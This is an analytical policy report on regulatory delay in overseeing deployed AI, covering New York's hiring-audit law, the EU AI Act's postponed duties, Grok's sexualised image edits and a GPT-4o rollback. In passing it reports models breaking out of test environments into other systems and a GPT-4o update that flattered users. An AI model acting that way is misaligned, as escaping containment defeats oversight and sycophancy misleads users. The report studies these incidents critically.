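The Comptroller's auditors examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaint-driven enforcement, which means waiting for people to report violations instead of looking for them. This method can catch a shop that overcharges, because customers can see the price, but it works poorly for hiring software. DCWP asks complainants to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, but an applicant who received no notice usually doesn't know that a tool was used.

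Mayuga testified in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, puts the number at two in two years.

Even people with a complaint had trouble reaching DCWP. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's public information line, never reached DCWP. There were 12 calls, according to the vendor's post, so the percentage is imprecise. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of the violation.

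DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Even if half of these were unfounded, the department would have missed most of the rest. Its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

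DCWP's choice of companies also weakened its review. It took them from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so every company it checked had at least tried to comply. DCWP could not find employers that used a covered tool and had posted nothing.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller's office found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. The law's text lets the city go to court to correct a violation and does not require a complaint first. But it creates no duty to inspect and no specific right to examine an employer's software.

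### The replies of the city and employers

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The point about resources is fair, but the lack of evidence means little because the department had hardly looked for any.

It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give complainants clearer instructions, track complaints better, consult the technology office, and hold interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. The accepted changes should improve how complaints are handled, but they do little for applicants who don't know they have grounds to complain.

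Employers' lawyers object mainly to uncertainty and cost. Fisher Phillips wrote of "uncharted waters" and significant compliance obligations, and noted that the details had changed several times before enforcement began. DLA Piper says that whether a tool is covered is "highly fact-specific". Wright and colleagues found one employer that had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool. A broader, simpler definition of covered tools would remove much of this uncertainty but bring more employers under the law.

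Publishing an audit also exposes an employer to lawsuits, and no federal body has promised to protect companies that publish in good faith. Such protection would encourage disclosure but could weaken the claims of applicants harmed by a tool.

### What changed in 2026

Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to lead DCWP. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. Levine's priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions. In a speech before a council hearing on AI in October, he emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

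In *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), the council also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. None of these steps changes the definition of a covered tool. In an August legal overview, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still named the Comptroller's audit as the notable development under Local Law 144.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Full-scale deployment of hiring software | varies by employer; no public record |
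| Law passed | November 2021 |
| Enforcement begins | July 2023 |
| First credible evidence that the law revealed few tools | by June 2024 |
| DCWP agrees to change its enforcement | December 2025 |
| Correction in effect | not established by November 2026 |

The department took about a year and a half to respond to the Cornell evidence, and did so only after another public body had audited the department. The oversight interval for the hiring tools cannot be calculated because nobody has recorded when employers began to use them, and the exposure is also unknown.

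### What the law did not supply

DCWP would need an inventory of hiring tools before it could enforce the law evenly. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, and that all audits be collected in one public place. An inventory that relies on self-reporting would still have gaps, as the Dutch algorithm register did. New York has the same difficulty with its own software, since it depends on its agencies to declare the AI tools they use, according to a state audit reported by City & State (2026).

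An inventory would also make active inspection practical. In February 2026, in a campaign unrelated to Local Law 144, DCWP inspected employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them (DCWP, 2026). It knew where to send the notices because employment agencies have to register. With a similar list of hiring tools, inspectors could check a random sample of employers, including those that had posted no audit, and estimate how many were breaking the law.

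Inspectors would need to be able to judge what they found. The 32 audits were already public, but the department missed the problems in them because it lacked expertise and procedures. The new research division could provide the expertise if the city assigns it to this work.

DCWP can penalise an employer for failing to have a hiring tool audited, but not for using a biased tool that has a valid audit. It refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights, and the EEOC would normally learn of a low impact ratio only through a complaint. Local Law 144 does not require anyone to send the published ratios to either body.

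## The EU AI Act: duties first, enforcement powers later

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Providers of these models had legal duties for a year before the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them. In July 2026 an amending law postponed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

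The Act places duties on both a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. New York's audit law, by contrast, binds only the employers and agencies that use hiring software.

### The timetable

The amending law is the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), usually called the Omnibus. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Without the Omnibus, the first high-risk duties would have started within a week.

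| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models released from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models; transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market; a new ban on systems that generate sexual imagery without consent |
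| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

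The Omnibus lengthened the transitional period, counted from the Act's entry into force, from 24 months to 40 for hiring and similar uses and from 36 months to 48 for regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension, because lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of tying the deadlines to the publication of technical standards. However, lawmakers also postponed the original dates, which were fixed too.

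### A year of duties without enforcement

Providers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents and loss of control over a model (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

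These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. For the next twelve months, the Commission could not compel a provider to hand over documents, open a model for testing or withdraw it. The year gave providers time to work with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Mätzler, a lawyer who saw the arrangement from the side of the model providers he represents, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision during that time was very cooperative.

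Cooperation worked less well when a company had reasons to hold back. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions similar access to its Claude Mythos model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* says Anthropic declined one meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers started in August.

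The Commission therefore knew which model it wanted to examine, but the law did not let it insist until a set date. In the terms used for the earlier cases, the legislature had built a minimum decision delay into the Act. Even with convincing evidence in September 2025 that a model was dangerous, the AI Office could not have ordered a correction for another eleven months.

### The first requests

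According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since August 2026 to test models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but at least some must have gone out earlier, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

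Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered how providers secure their models, whether outsiders test those models independently and how providers monitor them after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The August requests were legally binding, according to Mondaq, although they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading reply. The August requests concerned general-purpose models, so they fell under Article 91 of the Act instead. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) points out that they are only a preliminary step, which may lead to a formal investigation.

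The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. These may shorten the detection delay more than the requests do. In the Dutch case, the authority learned more from an informant than from questioning the tax administration.

The most serious matter before the Commission concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Foo (2026), both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public in July 2026. The Commission therefore received its first credible warning shortly before it had the power to respond.

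In October the AI Office was looking into both companies, and lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act has exemptions for research before a product's release, but providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks that arise during development. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission received the replies on 24 November (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*).

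Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information". It had announced no fine or corrective order under its new powers over models, so the decision delay had exceeded four months and the correction delay had not begun.

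Four months is not long for an investigation of this kind. NHTSA took 28 months to go from its second Autopilot investigation to a recall. Some campaigners still wanted quick action as a signal. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind a letter to the Commission, argued that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

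A harder problem is whether the AI Office can verify what it receives. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, objects that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office had over 140 staff, more than 40 of them working on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Omnibus promises the office "adequate resources" but does not specify a sum.

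The procedure for imposing fines was also unfinished in October. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office loses its power to fine an operator for a faulty AI system five years after the infringement ends. A draft of the detailed rules would restart that period after any of six investigative steps, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A long limit makes it harder for a company to escape a fine by stalling, but it puts no pressure on the regulator to decide quickly.

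### What the Act requires after deployment

Most of the systems in the earlier cases are not general-purpose models. A system that selects benefit applications or ranks job applicants falls under the high-risk rules, which do not yet apply. Those rules contain three main safeguards for the period after deployment.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this work to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. The officials at Toeslagen who could not see why the model had selected a file would probably not have met these requirements.

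Article 14 does not by itself provide effective oversight, because the human overseer it describes usually works for the deployer and may see only one case at a time.

The second safeguard is logging. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless another law requires a different period. This minimum is much shorter than the time it took to detect problems with the Dutch and Epic models. An investigator who arrives years after deployment might find logs for only the last six months. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but it describes the system's design and testing, not what happened to a particular applicant.

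Article 72 deals with faults that appear across many cases. It requires the provider to collect and analyse data, partly from deployers, on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, and to check whether the system still complies with the Act. In the sepsis case, this duty could have required Epic to compare the model's alerts with patients' outcomes in many hospitals, though Epic would still have been judging its own product.

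The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a standard form for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. The Parliament and Council say this lets providers adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. But if every provider reports different measures, an authority will struggle to tell which of 50 hiring tools performs worst.

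### Who checks the provider

Before a high-risk system can be sold, it must pass a conformity assessment, a first check on whether it meets the Act's requirements. For the sensitive uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, such as hiring, the provider does this assessment itself, except that biometric systems may need an outside body.

After a system is sold, national market surveillance authorities take over and can demand documents or order the provider to correct or withdraw it. But the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a tool for ranking CVs built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI. If another company licensed the same model and sold an identical tool, a national authority would supervise that company. In both cases, national authorities would supervise employers that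 use the tool and are unrelated to its provider.

This division could add to the decision delay when a fault first appears in one country and the AI Office has to act on it. The Omnibus gives the AI Office up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will take up a case, but sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. The AI Office can enter premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate, so a company would find it harder to withhold records than Toeslagen did.

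Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documents the Act requires. Under the Omnibus, they request these documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

The Act also creates an EU database of high-risk systems, which should give regulators part of the inventory that New York lacks. Providers of hiring tools must register their products, but private employers do not have to register their use of them. Providers must also register tools they consider exempt from the high-risk rules, but the Omnibus removed the requirement to summarise their reasons. The exemption is narrower than New York's, at least on paper, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, however much weight an employer gives its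 score.

### Systems already in use

Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system that is on the market before the high-risk duties begin is subject only to the Act's prohibitions, unless its design changes significantly on or after the start date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Components of certain large EU databases have until the end of that year.

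If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a type and model in the EU before the start date, the Omnibus also exempts later units of the same design. The number of people affected by an exempt system can therefore grow for years after the law begins to apply to its competitors.

In a hypothetical example, a provider launches a tool in March 2025 that ranks 10,000 job applicants a month across all its customers. The table shows when the high-risk duties would begin and how many people the tool would have ranked by then.

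| Case | Duties begin | Applicants ranked before then |
|---|---|---|
| Private employers, design unchanged | no date | no limit |
| Private employers, significant redesign in March 2028 | March 2028 | 360,000 |
| Tool intended for public authorities, design unchanged | by 2 August 2030 | up to 650,000 |
| Competing tool first sold in January 2028 | January 2028 | 0 |

In the first case, the law sets no end to the oversight interval. If a private company buys the 2025 tool in 2029, the Act does not require the company to assign a trained overseer or keep logs, or the provider to monitor the tool's performance. Data protection and equality law would still apply, but an applicant would have to prove discrimination without the records that the Act requires from newer tools. The dates in the table show only when the duties begin, and effective oversight may come later, as it did in New York.

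Providers also have a reason to release new products early. A redesigned version that reaches the market on 1 December 2027 would be exempt, but not if it were released two days later. After that date, the rule discourages improvement, because a provider that rebuilds an exempt model to remove bias may bring it under the Act.

The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. But a tool from 2025 has never had a conformity assessment, so there is no earlier plan to compare the change with. The provider will be the first to judge whether a change is significant, and an authority may not know that the tool exists, because exempt systems do not have to appear in the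 EU database.

The exemption may matter less for products that change quickly. A provider that replaces the language model inside its hiring tool every year will find it hard to argue that the design has stayed the same. It is less clear whether retraining an existing scorecard on new data counts as a design change. The exemption is likely to last longest for old systems that nobody has much reason to rebuild, where it may also be hardest to notice.

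### The case for postponement

The Parliament and Council said they moved the dates because the technical standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late.

Standards matter because the Act describes many duties in general terms. For instance, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy without saying how to measure the accuracy of a tool that ranks applicants. A harmonised standard translates the duty into tests, and a provider that passes them can presume that it complies. Without standards, each provider has to guess, and authorities in different countries may judge the same product differently. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to prepare for several interpretations, but a small one may withdraw its product or never launch it. Some medical devices also need an outside assessment, and a shortage of assessors could keep useful ones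 from patients.

The argument for waiting until authorities are ready is at least as strong. New York's audit law, enforced by an unprepared department, imposed costs on employers but gave applicants little protection. On this view, a competent authority in late 2027 is better than an unstaffed one in 2026.

### The case against it

The Omnibus leaves job applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants without the Act's protections for 16 more months. Some will lose a job or a loan because of a fault that monitoring would have revealed, and a later rule cannot restore the opportunity. The lawmakers' recitals refer to a significant increase in costs but do not estimate how much companies will save or how many people the delay will affect, so readers cannot check whether it was worthwhile.

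Some of the postponed duties also depend little on standards. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, to keep the logs it already has, or to name a trained person who may overrule the software. Lawmakers could have started these duties in August 2026 and postponed only the technical tests and outside assessments. The duty of public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before deploying it was also postponed, to December 2027. According to Uuk, the Commission was still collecting comments on a template for that assessment in November 2026.

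Governments were partly responsible for the delay, having known since 2024 that they had to set up authorities. The delay resembles the regulatory debt that Ramzanali and Lenhart describe in the United States, because governments lacked staff and institutions rather than knowledge of the harm. Postponement relieves the governments that were late and leaves the risk with the people subject to the systems.

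Because of Article 111, the postponement changes which systems the Act will ever cover, though both sides tend to discuss it as a matter of dates. A private hiring tool launched in January 2027 would have had to comply from its first day under the original timetable. Under the Omnibus, it is exempt until its design changes significantly. Late standards are a good reason to give that tool more time, but not to keep it exempt after the standards arrive.

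A better defence of the exemption rests on cost and reliance. A system lawfully bought in 2025 could not have been designed to meet standards that did not yet exist, and rebuilding it may cost more than replacing it. Withdrawing a system suddenly can also do harm, an objection that hospitals relying on a weak sepsis alert could have raised. These reasons justify a generous period for replacement, but they are less convincing for new copies sold in 2029, when the buyer could choose a compliant product.

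The Act sets deadlines for other existing systems. Providers of older general-purpose models have two years from when the duties began for new ones. Providers of generative systems already on the market had four months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their old high-risk systems comply. If that deadline had also applied to private systems, the hypothetical hiring tool could have been used for more than five years before its provider had to upgrade or withdraw it.

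## Grok's image editing and the speed of regulators

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which Elon Musk founded, and it also operates inside X, his social network. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature that let Grok alter photographs on request. People soon used it to sexualise pictures of real women and children without consent, and Grok posted the results publicly on X. Regulators contacted the company within a week, and it had restricted the feature by mid-January. By late 2026, neither the British regulator nor the European Commission had decided whether X had broken the law.

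### Three million images in eleven days

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. The CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. The New York Times (2026) reports that the sample included 101 sexualised images of children. Scaling these counts up to all 4.6 million images gives about 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children.

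The sample is large enough that sampling error has little effect on the overall figure. The estimate for images of children is less certain because the sample contained only 101 of them, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000, but that is a central estimate and the true figure could be lower.

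Classification adds further error, because a reviewer or a model has to judge from appearance whether a person is under 18 and whether a pose is sexual. The sample also covered all kinds of images that Grok made, so the 3 million may include invented people and adults who had agreed to the picture. The estimate therefore measures how much sexualised material Grok produced, and the number of victims remains unknown.

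Two other analyses support the order of magnitude. The New York Times used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. The Decoder gives a lower bound of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

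The Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against about 430,000 people over more than three years of national operation. Grok produced seven times as many sexualised images in 11 days. CCDH's figures put the total at 3 million, an average of about 273,000 a day. One person can appear in many images, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but they show that a short interval gives little protection when a system works this fast. If the rate was even, switching the feature off when AI Forensics published its findings would have prevented about 1.1 million of the images.

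The harm is also harder to undo than a wrongful debt. A government can cancel a debt and refund the money, though it cannot give back a lost home. Deleting an image from X does not remove the copies that other people have saved.

### The first four weeks

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X releases the editing feature |
| 5 January 2026 | AI Forensics publishes its measurements; Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, contacts X |
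| 9 January | X restricts the feature to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X adds technical limits on undressing people; California opens an investigation |
| Mid-January | Indonesia and Malaysia impose blocks |
| 16 January | California orders xAI to stop |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

The problem was detected seven days after release, if detection is dated from the AI Forensics report. According to The Independent, the company imposed its first restriction four days later and technical limits five days after that, 16 days after release. None of the other cases covered so far was corrected, even partially, this quickly.

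Detection was quick because Grok's output was public. Researchers could collect thousands of images without asking X for records, and the people in the photographs could recognise themselves. Nobody had to compare outcomes across a hospital's patients or wait for an informant.

The restriction of 9 January came on the day of Ofcom's deadline for X to explain how it was protecting British users. It reduced the number of people who could use the feature but did not change what the feature could do. Limiting use makes sense when a fault is still uncertain, but this fault was already clear, and no number of sexualised images of children is acceptable.

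The changes of 14 January went further but were also incomplete. According to CalMatters' *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026), X blocked some uses only where the images were illegal, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the effect unclear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app could still undress people in photographs. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) notes that Reuters found Grok kept producing sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. It is therefore not established when the correction took full effect.

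X made both changes before any British, European or Californian authority had ordered it to change the feature. It was under pressure from Ofcom's deadline, public outrage and possible fines in several places, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, puts the maximum British fine at £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court could order internet providers to block the site.

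Indonesia became the first country to suspend all access to Grok, according to Lokmat Times' *California Attorney General launches probe into Elon Musk's Grok* (2026). A government can impose a national block without first determining how the company assessed its risks. But a block also removes every harmless use, and it doesn't stop people abroad from making images of the country's residents.

California could act quickly partly because a new state law on pornographic deepfakes had taken effect about two weeks before. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, reminded prosecutors that they could use it. In a letter of 16 January, Bonta told xAI to stop creating and distributing the material, and ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse* reports that the company had five days to confirm what it was doing.

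### Why the investigations outlasted the emergency

Regulators can open an investigation on suspicion, but a finding must be able to survive an appeal. Beyond whether Grok made illegal images, Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk before changing its service, took appropriate steps to keep illegal content from users, and removed it quickly once it knew about it. Answering these questions requires internal documents and moderation records that outsiders cannot see. If Ofcom then believes X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one.

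| Authority | Opened | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | Evidence gathered; no provisional decision by mid-October |
| California attorney general | 14 January | Outcome not established |
| European Commission | 26 January | No outcome by 3 December |

In its October statement, Ofcom reported that it had used its formal powers to collect extensive information and would now determine whether X had complied. It had also found that some users who had not proved their age could still access pornography on X. X closed that gap after Ofcom raised it, which shows that an investigation can lead to fixes well before it reaches a verdict.

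Ofcom had less legal power over the standalone Grok service. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that UK law treats AI images shared on a social network like any other user content, but does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search multiple websites and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom said gaps in the law prevented it from investigating how people created illegal images inside the standalone service. The company still agreed to block images of real people in revealing clothing there, and later to keep pornography from UK users. These concessions are useful, but a regulator may struggle to enforce concessions it obtained by persuasion if the company changes its mind.

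The Commission is acting under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. On 5 January it said it was examining the images. That week it also ordered X to keep all documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. An early order like this prevents the problem the Dutch authority faced when it could not find the childcare model's first training records. But by early December the investigation was still open and the preservation period had almost run out.

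The Commission is mainly investigating whether X assessed Grok's risks before deploying it, as the DSA requires for a feature that significantly changes a platform's risks. Vergnolle, who has studied X's three annual risk reports, found that none mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is part of X's service, or at least a related system, so X was obliged to include it. If she is correct, X avoided scrutiny much as New York employers can by deciding that the audit law does not cover their software.

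She also cites internal documents, reported by *The Washington Post*, that describe a Grok safety team of two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million late that year. Even a well-written risk assessment would have achieved little without enough staff to act on it.

The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* reported that the Commission could impose interim measures, before any final decision, if X failed to make meaningful adjustments. The restrictions X introduced in January weakened the case for such measures, and the Commission then returned to the slower work of establishing a breach.

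The Commission's record suggests that such cases take years. An earlier case against X, over matters including its blue checkmarks, took two years and ended in a €120 million fine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department supported X's attempt to have that fine annulled, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach under the DSA but only three companies fined. The Commission replies to critics that its decisions must survive a court challenge and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. That is partly persuasive, because X did change its service. But if the most clear-cut kind of illegal content brings no ruling after ten months, other platforms have less reason to assess a risky feature before they release it.

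In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. They allege that the companies stripped safeguards from Grok, and they seek penalties and court orders under consumer protection law, according to Focal News' *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's xAI and X Over Grok's Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026). If true, the allegation would make the images a result of product design as well as users' misconduct. In January, Musk had publicly put the responsibility on users, saying they would face consequences for making illegal content.

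### The EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes what the ban covers:

- A provider may not put a system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such material.
- A provider may not put a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it.
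- A deployer may not use a system to create it.

The requirement for safety measures matters most for a product like Grok, which has many lawful uses. A provider cannot defend itself just by showing that it built the tool for another purpose. The ban also covers video and audio, and a breach can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The Commission initially doubted that a ban was necessary. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told members of the European Parliament that existing laws, starting with the DSA, were enough to ensure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. On 7 May, after the outrage over Grok, negotiators added the ban to the Omnibus. Lawmakers could move quickly because the Omnibus was already under negotiation, but the ban still began to apply 11 months after X released the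 feature.

The EU arguably already had the power it needed against X. Under the DSA, the Commission can order a platform to change or switch off a feature and fine it up to 6% of global turnover, as a law professor told EUobserver for *Grok's illegal online content* in the first days of the scandal. Vergnolle asks whether adding provisions is better than enforcing existing ones, and her doubt is reasonable for X. But Tech Policy Press points out a gap: the DSA applies to online platforms and search engines, so it does not cover an undressing app that runs on its own website. The ban applies directly to that app's maker, and victims can enforce it in court.

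The ban may miss much of what happened on X. It covers images that show a person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. A photograph altered to put someone in a bikini seems to show neither, yet many complaints about Grok concerned such pictures. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so providers do not yet have its final view on which images are banned or which safety measures count as reasonable.

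Enforcement began unevenly. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they stopped undressing apps from spreading through their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). App stores and search engines are sensible places to start, because a few companies control access to many small tools. But nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU remained accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

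### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

A developer willing to correct its own product can do so faster than any regulator. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI described the episode the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

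The company finished releasing the update on 25 April. By 27 April it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The correction was complete roughly four days after the release.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial appeared to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their impression. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

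The favourable signals were also poor evidence about this fault. People tend to like flattery, so a trial that measures what they like can reward it. The same preference had also influenced the model's training, to which OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that adding these ratings had weakened the signal that had previously kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI could easily correct the fault once it decided to. It ran every copy of the model itself, it still had the previous version, and few customers could have come to depend on an update that was days old. Hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model had none of these advantages. But OpenAI judged the fault and chose the remedy itself, and although users could see the flattery and complain about it, nobody outside the company could have made it withdraw the update. The quick correction depended on OpenAI agreeing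 with its critics, which would be less likely if a fault were profitable or hard to see.

### Export controls as an emergency brake

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newly launched models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited national security and used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night to be sure of complying.

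The models were unavailable to most users for almost three weeks. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the government let Anthropic partly restore Mythos 5 a few days before that period ended. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days between the order and its withdrawal. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

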